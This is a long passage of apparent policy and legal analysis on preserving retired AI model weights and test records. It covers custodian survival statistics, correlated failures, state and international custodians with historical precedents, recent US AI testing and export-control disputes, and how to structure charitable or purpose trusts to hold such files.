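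The survey includes only survivors, so it cannot show whether staying small helps a custodian last. Drawing conclusions from survivors alone is called survivorship bias. For example, if 95,000 small companies and 5,000 large ones started 200 years ago, and 90 small ones and ten large ones are left, small companies make up 90% of the survivors even though a large company was about twice as likely to survive. To learn whether size helps, a researcher also needs to know how many companies of each size failed. Daepp and colleagues had that information for listed companies, and found that the ones that started larger lasted longer.

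The same bias once made government agencies look almost immortal. Lewis explains that an earlier study by Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. An agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 was on neither list, so it could not count as a failure.

Rose's figures show that a constant hazard rate cannot describe all companies over centuries. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a rate of about 10% a year, 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200, but the survey found thousands of companies that had reached 200.

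One explanation is that most groups mix fragile organisations with durable ones. Suppose 90 archives have a half-life of ten years and ten have a half-life of 100 years. After fifty years, about three of the 90 and seven of the ten are left. The group's hazard rate has fallen because most of the survivors are durable, although no single archive has become safer. A long history is therefore some evidence that a custodian will last, but no guarantee. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578 and reputedly the oldest in the world, went into liquidation in 2006, and another company bought its assets.

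When a proposed custodian cites its age, a depositor should ask how many similar institutions were founded around the same time and what happened to them.

### The arithmetic for one custodian and for three

A half-life of ten years is a reasonable starting assumption for an ordinary organisation with no special protection. It is close to the middle of the estimates for listed companies and more cautious than the figure for federal agencies. It means the organisation has a 6.7% chance of ceasing to exist in any given year. Thirty years is three half-lives, so the chance that one custodian survives that long is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%, and the chance that it survives fifty years is 3.1%.

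Choosing a better custodian helps, but not enough. To have a 90% chance of lasting fifty years, a single institution would need a half-life of about 330 years, well beyond any estimate above.

Suppose three custodians each hold a full copy and their failures are independent, meaning the end of one does not change the chances of the others. Each has an 87.5% chance of ending within thirty years. The chance that all three end is 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875, or 67%, so the chance that at least one survives is 33%. Over fifty years, that chance falls to 9%.

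The risk of losing the files is much lower if someone replaces each custodian that fails. Suppose a replacement has a full copy by the end of the year in which a custodian fails, so that every year starts with three working custodians. The files are then lost only if all three fail in the same year. The chance of this in any one year is 0.067 × 0.067 × 0.067, or about 1 in 3,300. That adds up to about 0.9% over thirty years and 1.5% over fifty.

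The table repeats the calculation for other half-lives.

| Half-life | Hazard rate per year | One custodian survives 30 years | One custodian survives 50 years | At least one of three survives 30 years, with no replacement | All three fail in the same year at some point in 30 years, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 9.4% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 33% | 0.9% |
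| 12 years | 5.6% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 35.4% | 17.7% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 66.0% | 50.0% | 96% | Less than 0.01% |

Three custodians that each have a half-life of seven years, and are replaced when they fail, are far safer than a single custodian with a half-life of fifty years. A depositor should therefore put at least as much effort into arranging replacements as into finding the most durable institution.

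Replacing failed custodians takes work, however. With a ten-year half-life, three custodians will need about six replacements in thirty years and ten in fifty. Each time, someone has to notice the failure, find a willing institution, agree terms with it and copy the files from a surviving custodian. If someone checks on the custodians and replaces the failed ones only every two years, the chance of losing all three within thirty years rises from 0.9% to 3.2%. At five-year intervals, the chance is 14%.

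Altman and Landau (2019), in *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, simulated collections of files held on several storage services. They assumed that a service gives no notice when it fails, so the owner finds out only by checking. Five copies with a yearly check could protect a collection for 30 to 100 years only if the services had half-lives of at least eight to ten years, which Altman and Landau consider optimistic. Checking more often made up for shorter half-lives. Checking whether a service still exists takes little effort, since the owner needs to retrieve only a few files.

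### When custodians fail together

The 0.9% figure is correct only if the custodians fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an event that ends all three at once, such as the collapse of a funder that supports them all. Over thirty years that event has a 26% chance of occurring, which raises the total chance of losing every copy from 0.9% to about 27%. Adding a fourth custodian with the same funder would reduce this only to 26%. Even if the yearly chance of the shared event were 0.1%, the total would be 3.8%, about four times the 0.9% for independent custodians.

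Baker, Shah and colleagues found the same effect with a different model in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*. In their example, two disks hold the same data and someone checks them three times a year, which gives a 0.8% chance of loss in fifty years. If one disk's failure makes the other fail ten times sooner on average, the chance rises to 7.8%. Each extra copy then also brings only a tenth of the improvement that an independent one would. Real correlations are hard to measure, and the factor of ten is an assumption that Baker and colleagues consider conservative.

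A shared funder is probably the easiest link to overlook, because institutions with different names and addresses can depend on the same budget. *A decentralized future for the open-science databases* (2025) warns that scientific databases are vulnerable when they rely on one national government for money and one institution for storage and management. A shared parent organisation also exposes several collections to a single decision. In 2019 the US National Library of Medicine reorganised its toxicology resources, which accounts for eight of the data transfers that Strecker and colleagues recorded. The library announced the changes in advance and documented where the data went, so users could still trace it.

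One government can also withdraw from many organisations at once. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations (Sobhan, *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations*, 2026). The order ended American participation in and funding for 31 UN bodies and 35 others (JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). The immediate financial effect was smaller than one might expect from 66 withdrawals. The Center for Global Development calculates that the organisations the country has left, including the World Health Organization and UNESCO, received 4% of its reported spending on international organisations in 2023, or less than 1% without those two. An organisation can survive losing a member, but custodians that relied on the same large contributor would all have come under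 pressure in the same week.

Custodians in one country or region are also exposed to the same wars and political crises. About 5% of the world's intergovernmental organisations ended during the 1980s, compared with 29% during the 1940s. Among European ones, 67% ended during the 1940s. An average hazard rate hides this difference between calm and violent decades. Keeping copies at separate sites within a region may not be enough. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre that was destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup site across the river took over correctly, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually failed too.

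Shared suppliers are harder to see from outside. Three archives that rent storage from the same cloud company could all lose their copies if that company fails. Altman and Landau say that a model should treat such a dependency as a shock that hits several custodians together. Shared software carries a similar risk. The blog post *Correlated Failures* (2021) gives the example of ransomware, which can destroy every copy, however many there are, and is left out of forecasts based on disk reliability. Copies of encrypted weights may also depend on a single key, and losing it would make every copy useless.

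Keeping more copies and checking them more often helps only up to a point. When Altman and Landau simulated frequent shocks that each removed three storage services at once, even nine copies with monthly checks could not protect the collection, though eight copies with weekly checks might. An institution that has to negotiate custody of a model's weights cannot arrange a replacement within a week, as a storage customer can by opening a new account.

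A depositor should ask each candidate who funds it, which government could close it, and whose storage and software it uses. Suppose two of a depositor's three custodians are university archives in one country that depend on the same research council, and the third is a privately funded foundation abroad. If the council withdrew its support, only the foundation would be left, so the estimate should count the two universities as one custodian for that risk.

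## Judging a state or intergovernmental body as custodian

US federal agencies last, on average, only somewhat longer than listed companies, so durability is a weak reason to choose a state as custodian. A better reason is that states have powers no trust, cooperative or archive can obtain by contract. Those powers also let a government keep secrets, change the rules and use what it holds. Governments have a mixed record of looking after things that are dangerous or embarrassing to them.

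### What only a state can do

A state can require developers to deposit material, while a private custodian receives only what they agree to give it. France has required printers to hand over copies of books since 1537, and British publishers must send the British Library each new printed work within a month. A similar law for AI could cover a model that a company trained, tested and then shelved. The current EU, California and New York rules cover only documents.

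A state can also prosecute thieves, including members of its own staff. It can classify the weights of a dangerous model, or test outputs that contain instructions for a weapon, which makes disclosing them a crime. It can pay for storage out of taxes, and the 60 terabytes needed for three copies of ten large snapshots would take up a tiny share of a national budget. It can keep the files in buildings with armed guards and vetted staff, as it already does with nuclear material.

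A large store is a more attractive target for theft, so even strong security does not remove the risk. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

A state's power over law and public spending makes its promises less credible in one respect. A legislature can repeal the statute that set up a repository or stop funding it, whereas a company that signs a deposit agreement can't rewrite contract law afterwards.

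### The legal forms

Who can demand answers about the files depends on which body holds them. A national archive exists to preserve records, and the law usually restricts what it and other agencies may destroy. Under freedom-of-information laws, a person whose request an agency refuses can generally challenge the refusal in court. The archive's leadership may be less secure than these legal protections. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, and the Secretary of State became acting archivist.

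A regulator keeps files to enforce rules, and has little reason to hold them once it can no longer enforce those rules. A security agency offers the best protection against theft but is the least open to public scrutiny. It answers mainly to internal inspectors and to legislative committees that meet in private.

An international repository is governed by a treaty or by the rules of an existing organisation. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are, so a host government may not search or seize them. The UN also can't be sued unless it waives its immunity, which leaves a depositor dependent on the member states. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *What Kills International Organisations* that outside shocks were a leading cause of such organisations ending, and that new ones with few members were less likely to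 survive. Adding a repository to an old organisation with many members is therefore safer than founding a new organisation to run it.

| Form | Who can demand an answer | What outsiders can see | Main risk to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| National archive | Legislature, auditors, courts, people who request records | Catalogues and opened files | Political control of its leadership and budget |
| Regulator's file | Legislature, courts, the company that supplied the file | What the law does not exempt | Disposal once the file has no enforcement use |
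| Security agency | Internal inspectors, closed legislative committees | Very little | Use for the agency's own purposes |
| International repository | Member states | What members agree to publish | Withdrawal of members or money |

### The smallpox stocks

The remaining stocks of smallpox virus are the nearest precedent for an internationally supervised store of something dangerous. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and dozens of laboratories destroyed or surrendered their samples. Since the mid-1980s the WHO has authorised only two stocks, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Russia, now at the Vector laboratory in Siberia. WHO teams inspect both sites, and a WHO committee reviews research with the virus. No theft or escape from either stock is publicly known.

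The arrangement for keeping the last known smallpox virus stocks in the United States and Russia has been less successful at ending on time. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, set a 1999 date for destroying both stocks. It has postponed destruction ever since, partly because the two countries wanted to continue research. Parties to a custody agreement that leaves destruction to a later vote should expect similar delays.

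In July 2014 a government scientist clearing a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, found boxes of old vials, six of which contained smallpox virus from around the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The laboratory had moved from the National Institutes of Health to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972, and the boxes had stayed behind. For three decades the WHO had inspected the declared American stock, while these vials sat in unlocked storage and were not listed in any inventory.

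Inspectors can check only what a custodian declares. Copies of a model's weights are much easier to make and forget than vials of smallpox virus, so an agency that receives weights for testing should log every copy and count them again after any reorganisation. The United States has left the WHO, which gives the organisation less leverage over one of the two governments whose smallpox stocks it supervises.

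### Fogbank

When the US nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, set out to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by Trident missiles, it found that it no longer knew how to make one of the warhead's materials, a classified substance code-named Fogbank. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, the agency needed a new plant because it had demolished the old one in the 1990s. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency had spent $69 million on problems producing Fogbank and that the date for the first refurbished warhead had slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

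The auditors found that the agency had kept few records of the original process. In a reply available from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency blamed the plant's closure and the retirement of experienced staff. It also said it had solved the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that part of the trouble came from modern cleaning, which removed an essential impurity present in the original ingredients. The people who first made Fogbank had not recorded the impurity because they did not know it mattered.

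The US government lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, even though it still had the warheads, the money and a strong motive to keep that knowledge. It eventually recovered the knowledge, which a custodian with a small budget might not have managed. A security agency could similarly lose the ability to run an AI model if it kept the weights but lost the inference code or its settings. Having staff run each stored model every few years would help, ideally staff who had not worked on it before. Secrecy makes gaps in the instructions harder to catch because fewer people can see them.

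### Britain's migrated archives

As British colonies approached independence, officials sent many of their sensitive files to Britain and destroyed others, burning some and sinking some at sea. Their instructions were to keep from the new governments anything that might embarrass Britain or expose informers.

The Foreign Office kept the surviving files out of the public archives for decades. In 2011 it acknowledged holding about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies at Hanslope Park, a secure government site in Buckinghamshire. Kenyans who had suffered torture in British detention camps in the 1950s were suing the government at the time. Historians working for the claimants had identified gaps in the public record, and the court case forced a search. The government settled with more than 5,000 claimants in 2013 for £19.9 million, and moved the files to the National Archives.

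The paper records survived for half a century in good condition, but the custody failed as a means of accountability because the custodian was also the likely defendant and controlled the catalogue. Some evaluation records could put a government in the same position, for example tests of a model that its army or police later used. Outsiders cannot ask for a record they do not know exists, so a public list of holdings is worth having even when the contents must stay secret.

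### Federal data in 2025

In early 2025 US health agencies took down web pages and datasets to comply with an executive order on gender. Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued, and on 11 February a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore pages its members relied on. In May the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of weather disasters costing a billion dollars or more. The scientist who had run it later continued the work at Climate Central, a non-profit.

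Altered records are harder to notice than removed ones. Freilich and Kesselheim reported in *The Lancet* in July 2025 that about half of the 232 federal health datasets they examined had been substantially changed, mostly by replacing the word "gender" with "sex", and that agencies had logged few of the changes. A reader can detect this failure of fixity at once by comparing hashes, provided that someone outside the government recorded the original hash.

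Outside copies did much to limit the damage. Harvard Law School's library, for instance, copied more than 311,000 datasets listed on the government's data portal. Outsiders could make these copies because the data were public, but they could not have copied classified weights.

### Whether insulated agencies last longer

A depositor might hope to avoid political interference by choosing an agency that the president cannot easily control. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis tested whether such agencies last longer, using a slightly revised version of his earlier data. He looked at five protections:

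- Congress created the agency by statute, and the president did not do so by order.
- The president could not reorganise it under special powers that Congress granted for much of the period.
- Its budget request bypassed normal review by the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House.
- Its leaders served fixed terms.
- The law limited how many of its leaders could come from one party.

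All five features were associated with longer agency lives. With other factors held at their averages, agencies outside normal budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for the rest. The difference was smaller for agencies with fixed terms, which had a 35% chance compared with 25% for those without, and the statistical evidence for it was the weakest of the five. Only one agency with protection against reorganisation ended, so the estimated size of that effect is unreliable.

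Lewis argues that Congress rarely wants to abolish an agency whose policies suit its middle members. Those members' views change more slowly than the White House's, so an agency the president can't steer stays closer to them. Agencies with fixed terms and party limits also lasted longer, even though those protections do little to make abolition harder. Lewis takes this as support for his view over the rival explanation that protected agencies last because they are harder to abolish. He had no direct measure of agencies' policies, so the part of his argument about policy remains an assumption.

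A depositor can also use his model to estimate the combined effect of an agency's features. The model treats the logarithm of an agency's lifetime as normally distributed, so the chance of surviving t years is 1 − Φ((ln t − u)/1.39). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and u is the sum of a constant, 2.26, and a coefficient for each feature. Since u is on a logarithmic scale, each feature multiplies the median lifetime. For example, creation by statute adds 0.49 to u, so it multiplies the median by about 1.6. The table applies Lewis's coefficients to a permanent agency with no regulatory or judicial role.

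| Design of the agency | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by executive action, no protection | 10 years | 12% |
| Created by statute | 16 years | 20% |
| Created by statute, run by a commission without fixed terms or party limits | 8 years | 9% |
| Created by statute, run by a commission with both | 38 years | 43% |
| Created by statute, single head, outside normal budget review | 64 years | 57% |

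The figures are rough, since only 39 of the 423 agencies were exempt from normal budget review and only 23 had party limits. But they suggest that a board alone does not protect an agency, because commissions without safeguards fared worse than agencies with a single head.

Fixed terms may now protect a custodian agency less than they protected agencies in the period Lewis studied. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let some of those dismissals take effect while the cases continued. Congress can also close an agency that is protected from the president, as it did in 1995 with its own Office of Technology Assessment, which was outside White House budget review.

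However, Lewis notes that when an agency ended, its functions almost always passed to another, so the files would probably have moved too. The remaining objection, which Lewis himself raises, is that an agency insulated from the president is also less accountable to an elected official. Insulation may still be worthwhile for a custodian, but only if somebody else can inspect the agency.

### What governments hold on AI now

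Governments already hold evaluation records because they test models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models that developers agree to give it access to. Anthropic, for example, worked with it on safeguards for the Fable 5 model. The institute publishes selected findings and some of its testing software. Its prompts, transcripts and scores are government records, so freedom-of-information law applies, with exemptions for national security and commercial secrets. Records that officials select for permanent preservation should reach the National Archives after about 20 years. This is a better arrangement for long-term preservation than most developers offer, but it depends on officials selecting the test records.

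The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and xAI as new partners, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements date from 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Gizmodo, citing unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models.

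The US government put into effect a new executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that this moves review from the civilian standards office that had run it to the security establishment.

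The order provides for temporary access under confidentiality terms, not custody. It does not require anyone to keep a model, its documentation or the test results. It also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer or researcher could not use it to sue over a lost file.

A regulator's records may be closed to the public from the start, as in California. Developers there must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts those reports from public-records requests and sets no end date for the exemption. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the public will get a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. That report could show that incidents were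 rising, but it would not let a later investigator connect an incident to a particular version of a model.

### The dispute over the testing framework

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by early August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies were to see the details. The Next Web quotes an official as saying that the tests and the threshold for covered models were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but would not be published.

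Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework and related documents in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. Officials still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

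The government's letter of 30 October came with an index of the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order that officials cite for the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access, which the government treats partly as confidential commercial information.

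Officials are withholding the framework partly under the exemption for national security. That exemption covers only properly classified material, and the official in August had called the framework unclassified. Both positions can be lawful, because an agency may classify a document after someone requests it, but no court has tested them yet. This matters to a depositor because a state custodian can make a record more secret after receiving it, and outsiders then have to sue to find out why.

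The index is still useful. Freedom-of-information law obliged the government to account for what it withheld, so the public knows that a seven-page framework exists and what date officials gave it. Before 2011, nobody outside the Foreign Office knew as much about the migrated archives.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own staff, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to shut off both models for every customer to comply. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration of this bypass had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could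 also find.

The department later eased the order for named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press, and access returned more widely on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organisations.

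The legal basis for treating remote use of a model as an export was doubtful. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who prompts a model and reads its answer never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating that exchange as a release "a considerable stretch". Lawfare adds that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' remote use of American software. The government's best reply is probably that someone can use a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it.

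A custodian is in a weaker legal position than a chatbot's user, because it receives the actual files. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights probably is a release of technology. If the government imposed such a licence requirement on a stored model, then:

- an American developer would need a licence to deposit the weights with a foreign or international repository;
- an American archive could not let a foreign technician work on them without one;
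- a repository abroad might need American permission to pass them to a successor, since the rules also cover re-export and transfers within a country.

The department can impose the requirement on a single company by confidential letter, without notice. A depositor who wants a copy abroad should therefore get any necessary licence at the start, and it should also cover the successor. Weights that a developer has already published are easier to move, because the regulations make an exception for widely disseminated software.

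The order showed how quickly a government can cut off public access to a model, which may be outsiders' only evidence that its weights still exist. Most of Fable 5's users had no access for 19 days, although the order did not destroy anything.

### The case for a state custodian

Supporters of state custody have a strong argument even if they accept all of these failures. A voluntary arrangement will miss the models that matter most, because a developer has the least reason to deposit a model that might be evidence against it. Only a law can require developers to deposit those models. A university archive also cannot protect a model dangerous enough for foreign intelligence services to want, and few private institutions could vet staff or respond to an armed intrusion.

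Public money also lets an archive keep old models without needing customers, which many private repositories cannot do. Demand for these models is low in most years but may be urgent in one, so keeping them is more reasonable as a public service than as a business. If the agency holding the files closes, the state can have another take over its work, as Lewis found usually happens.

Legitimacy is another argument for a government custodian. Somebody must decide who may run a dangerous model again or destroy it, and a government answerable to voters has a better claim to make that decision than a company's board or a group of trustees. Even parties that objected to the June order accept some government power here. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto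 Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on many issues, Conner argues that the executive may need to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and review by the courts.

The history above supports part of this case. The authorised smallpox stocks have stayed secure, the migrated archives survived, and the nuclear agency had the resources to remake Fogbank. Governments have guarded objects well but have been less reliable at keeping the knowledge needed to use them and at admitting what they hold.

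### Who can check the government

A government that takes custody of a model may also be the developer's regulator and customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led to litigation, while the Commerce Department kept a testing agreement with the company. The Atlantic Council treats this as inconsistency. For a custodian it is also a conflict of interest, because one part of the government could use the deposited files in its dispute with the depositor.

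The government also has its own uses for the models. The Congressional Research Service reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". That aim is legitimate, but it creates an ongoing temptation to put archived models to use. Doing so would be purpose drift even if every file remained intact.

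A state custodian can also put pressure on depositors through its control over model releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the present American arrangement as a de facto licensing system, and points out that nobody outside it knows which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other governments. A company that needs approval for its next model is unlikely to sue over the handling of its last one, so the party normally best placed to enforce a custody agreement may not do so.

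Outsiders can put pressure on a state custodian, within limits. Auditors who answer to the legislature and had access to classified material exposed the Fogbank problem. Courts made the Foreign Office search its files and US health agencies restore their web pages, but in both cases somebody first had to know what was missing and have standing to sue. International inspectors have supervised the smallpox stocks for decades, but only with the consent of the governments concerned. A president's appointees are the weakest check, because the president may be able to replace them.

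A depositor considering a state should ask for a statute that names the custodian and limits the purposes for which anyone may run the model. The statute should also require a public list of holdings, let the legislature's auditor inspect them, and make the custodian record each use. Lawmakers could repeal these rules, but they would have to do so in public. The depositor should also give the hashes, and any records that are safe to share, to an institution that the same government neither funds nor controls. This outside copy is essential for tests of a model the government has used, since the state holding the records may later be a defendant in a case about that use.

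## Setting up a trust and making its duties enforceable

A trust puts its trustees under legal duties that they did not write and cannot repeal. If they breach those duties by losing, selling or misusing what they hold, a court can make them pay, reverse the sale or replace them. Judges have enforced these duties for centuries, so a depositor does not have to invent them. But a court acts only when someone with standing asks it to, and the people who will most need an old model's records may not have been born when a breach occurs.

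### How a trust divides ownership from benefit

Suppose a developer wants an archive company, here called Keeper, to hold a retired model's weights for researchers. Setting up the trust takes four steps:

1. The developer, known as the settlor, signs a deed that names the trustee, the property, and the people or purpose the trust will serve.
2. It transfers the property to Keeper, which becomes the legal owner and can sign storage contracts, buy insurance and sue a thief.
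3. Keeper may use those powers only for the researchers or the purpose in the deed. The benefit of the property goes to them, and Keeper gets only its fee.
4. The developer gives up control, except for any powers that the deed reserves to it.

If the trust is revocable, the developer, as settlor, could take the weights back when it is sued. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted, a settlor can revoke a trust unless the deed expressly makes it irrevocable. Under English law, a trust is presumed irrevocable.

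If Keeper goes bankrupt, its creditors can take what it owns for itself, such as its office furniture and spare servers. They normally can't take the weights, because a creditor can claim only what the debtor was free to use for its own benefit, and Keeper was never free to use the weights that way. A court can then appoint another trustee. If Keeper had bought the weights, they would be among the assets for sale.

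This protection has limits. Keeper must keep the trust's property separate and identifiable, so storing the weights among its files on a shared server could lead to a dispute. A storage company that Keeper hired for the trust can claim its fees from the trust's money. The developer's creditors may be able to undo the transfer if the developer was insolvent when it made the gift, so a developer should set up the trust while its finances are sound.

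Weights are also hard to place in trust, because a trust needs property and English courts have generally refused to treat information as property. It is uncertain whether copyright covers the numbers a training run produces. A careful deed would transfer things that courts do recognise, such as the storage drives, any copyright or trade-secret rights in the files, and the benefit of a contract in which the developer promises not to interfere. If the developer keeps its own copy, the trust protects only the copy transferred to it.

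### Which kind of trust can hold weights for future researchers

A private trust benefits particular people, and a court must be able to tell who they are. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English court refused to uphold a gift for whatever benevolent purposes the bishop chose, because nobody could have asked a court to enforce it. A private trust for "the public" or "future researchers" would fail for the same reason. A trust for six named universities would be valid, but in England beneficiaries who are all adults or institutions can agree to end a trust and divide the property.

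A charitable trust serves a purpose instead of named people. The law must recognise that purpose as charitable, and it must benefit the public. Education and scientific research qualify. English courts accept research only if the subject is useful and the public will eventually get the results, so a trust that kept weights sealed forever would have trouble qualifying. A dark archive, which keeps material closed until an agreed condition is met, should qualify if the deed specifies when and how researchers will get access. The deed should state the trust's purpose as research or education rather than campaigning for a change in the law, which English law does not treat as charitable.

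A non-charitable purpose trust also has no beneficiaries. Traditional English law allows such trusts only in a few odd cases, such as the upkeep of a grave. Delaware permits them and lets them last indefinitely, and several offshore jurisdictions have similar laws. Such a trust could hold weights for a purpose that charity law might reject, such as preserving a model for the model's own sake.

| Form | Whom or what it serves | How long it can last | Who can normally enforce it | Use for future researchers |
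|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private trust | Identifiable people or institutions | Up to 125 years in England; varies by US state | The beneficiaries | Only through institutions named in the deed |
| Charitable trust | A recognised public purpose | Indefinitely | Attorney general or charity regulator | Suitable, if the deed provides for eventual access |
| Non-charitable purpose trust | Any lawful and sufficiently clear purpose, where local law allows it | Indefinitely in Delaware; 21 years under the Uniform Trust Code's standard text | An enforcer whom the deed names or a court appoints | Suitable where local law allows it and the enforcer is reliable |

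A charitable trust is the better choice for most depositors. It is valid in almost every jurisdiction that recognises trusts, and a public official can enforce it even if no private enforcer remains.

### What trustees must do

**Loyalty.** A trustee must act only for the beneficiaries or the purpose. It has a conflict of interest if its fee comes each year from the developer whose evaluation records it holds. When a plaintiff asks to see those records, the trustee may have a good reason to refuse, such as confidentiality, but it also risks its income by agreeing. Unless the deed or a court has authorised the arrangement, a court can make the trustee give up its profit even if it acted honestly and the trust lost nothing. But a developer's lawyer can write an authorisation into the deed, so a depositor should insist that the developer pay a lump sum at the start, or that a trustee with no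 link to the developer decide on requests for its records.

The duty of **prudence** requires trustees to use reasonable care, skill and caution, and courts expect more from a trustee that claims professional expertise. A law firm that put the only copy of the weights on one hard drive and left the drive in a safe for ten years would probably be in breach, which would give the depositor a remedy. The firm could meet the duty by hiring a competent archive and checking the archive's work. Courts judge how the trustee behaved, so a trustee that kept several tested copies might owe nothing even if it lost them all in a war.

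**Impartiality.** Where a trust serves both present and future beneficiaries, the trustee can't favour one group at the other's expense. Today's researchers might ask a trustee to publish all the questions from an old safety test. If the questions then entered the training data of new models, researchers twenty years later could not use them to compare those models fairly with older ones. The trustee could instead publish only some of the questions and let today's researchers use the rest under confidentiality terms. The trustee has to consider both groups and be able to give reasons for its decision, but it does not have to treat them equally.

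**Accounting.** A trustee must keep records, keep the trust's property separate from its own and report on both. For a model, a useful annual account would list every copy, its location and hash, the date of its last successful test, each person who used it and the money spent. Such an account would have exposed the kind of gap that left smallpox vials in an unlocked American storeroom, if an outsider had compared each year's list with the last.

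A deed can weaken these duties. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal upheld a clause that freed trustees from liability for any loss not caused by their own actual fraud, even if gross negligence caused it. In American states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, a deed can excuse ordinary carelessness but not bad faith or reckless indifference. Professional trustees often ask for such a clause, but a depositor should refuse it and offer to pay for insurance instead, because careless storage is one of the most likely ways to lose a file.

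### Who can take the trustee to court

Beneficiaries of a private trust can sue to enforce the trustees' duties. Because nobody owns the benefit of a charitable trust, enforcement falls mainly to a public official, usually the state attorney general in the United States. In England, the Charity Commission can investigate a charity and remove its trustees, and the Attorney General can also sue.

Members of the public generally have no standing to sue, even if they care about the charity. This protects trustees from frequent lawsuits, but it leaves enforcement to offices with small staffs and many charities to watch. An official may also have political reasons to stay out of a case. If a trust held tests of a model that the state police had used, the state's attorney general might be defending the police in court while also supervising the trust.

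A depositor can increase the number of parties able to enforce the trust. The Uniform Trust Code lets the settlor sue to enforce a charitable trust, but a developer acting as settlor has little motive to demand better care of evidence against it, and may no longer exist. The code also gives a charity named in the deed as a recipient many of the rights of a beneficiary, including the right to information. A deed could therefore entitle three universities in different countries to copies or access, which would give each of them standing and a reason to complain.

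Whoever sets up a purpose trust needs to give its enforcer the right to inspect the files, money for legal costs and a way to appoint a successor. Without the money, the right to sue would be of little use against a trustee that can pay its lawyers from the trust.

### Time limits and failed purposes

Judges have long disliked private arrangements that tie up property forever. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. England replaced this with a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts in 2010, and many American states have extended or abolished the limit. Charitable trusts can continue indefinitely.

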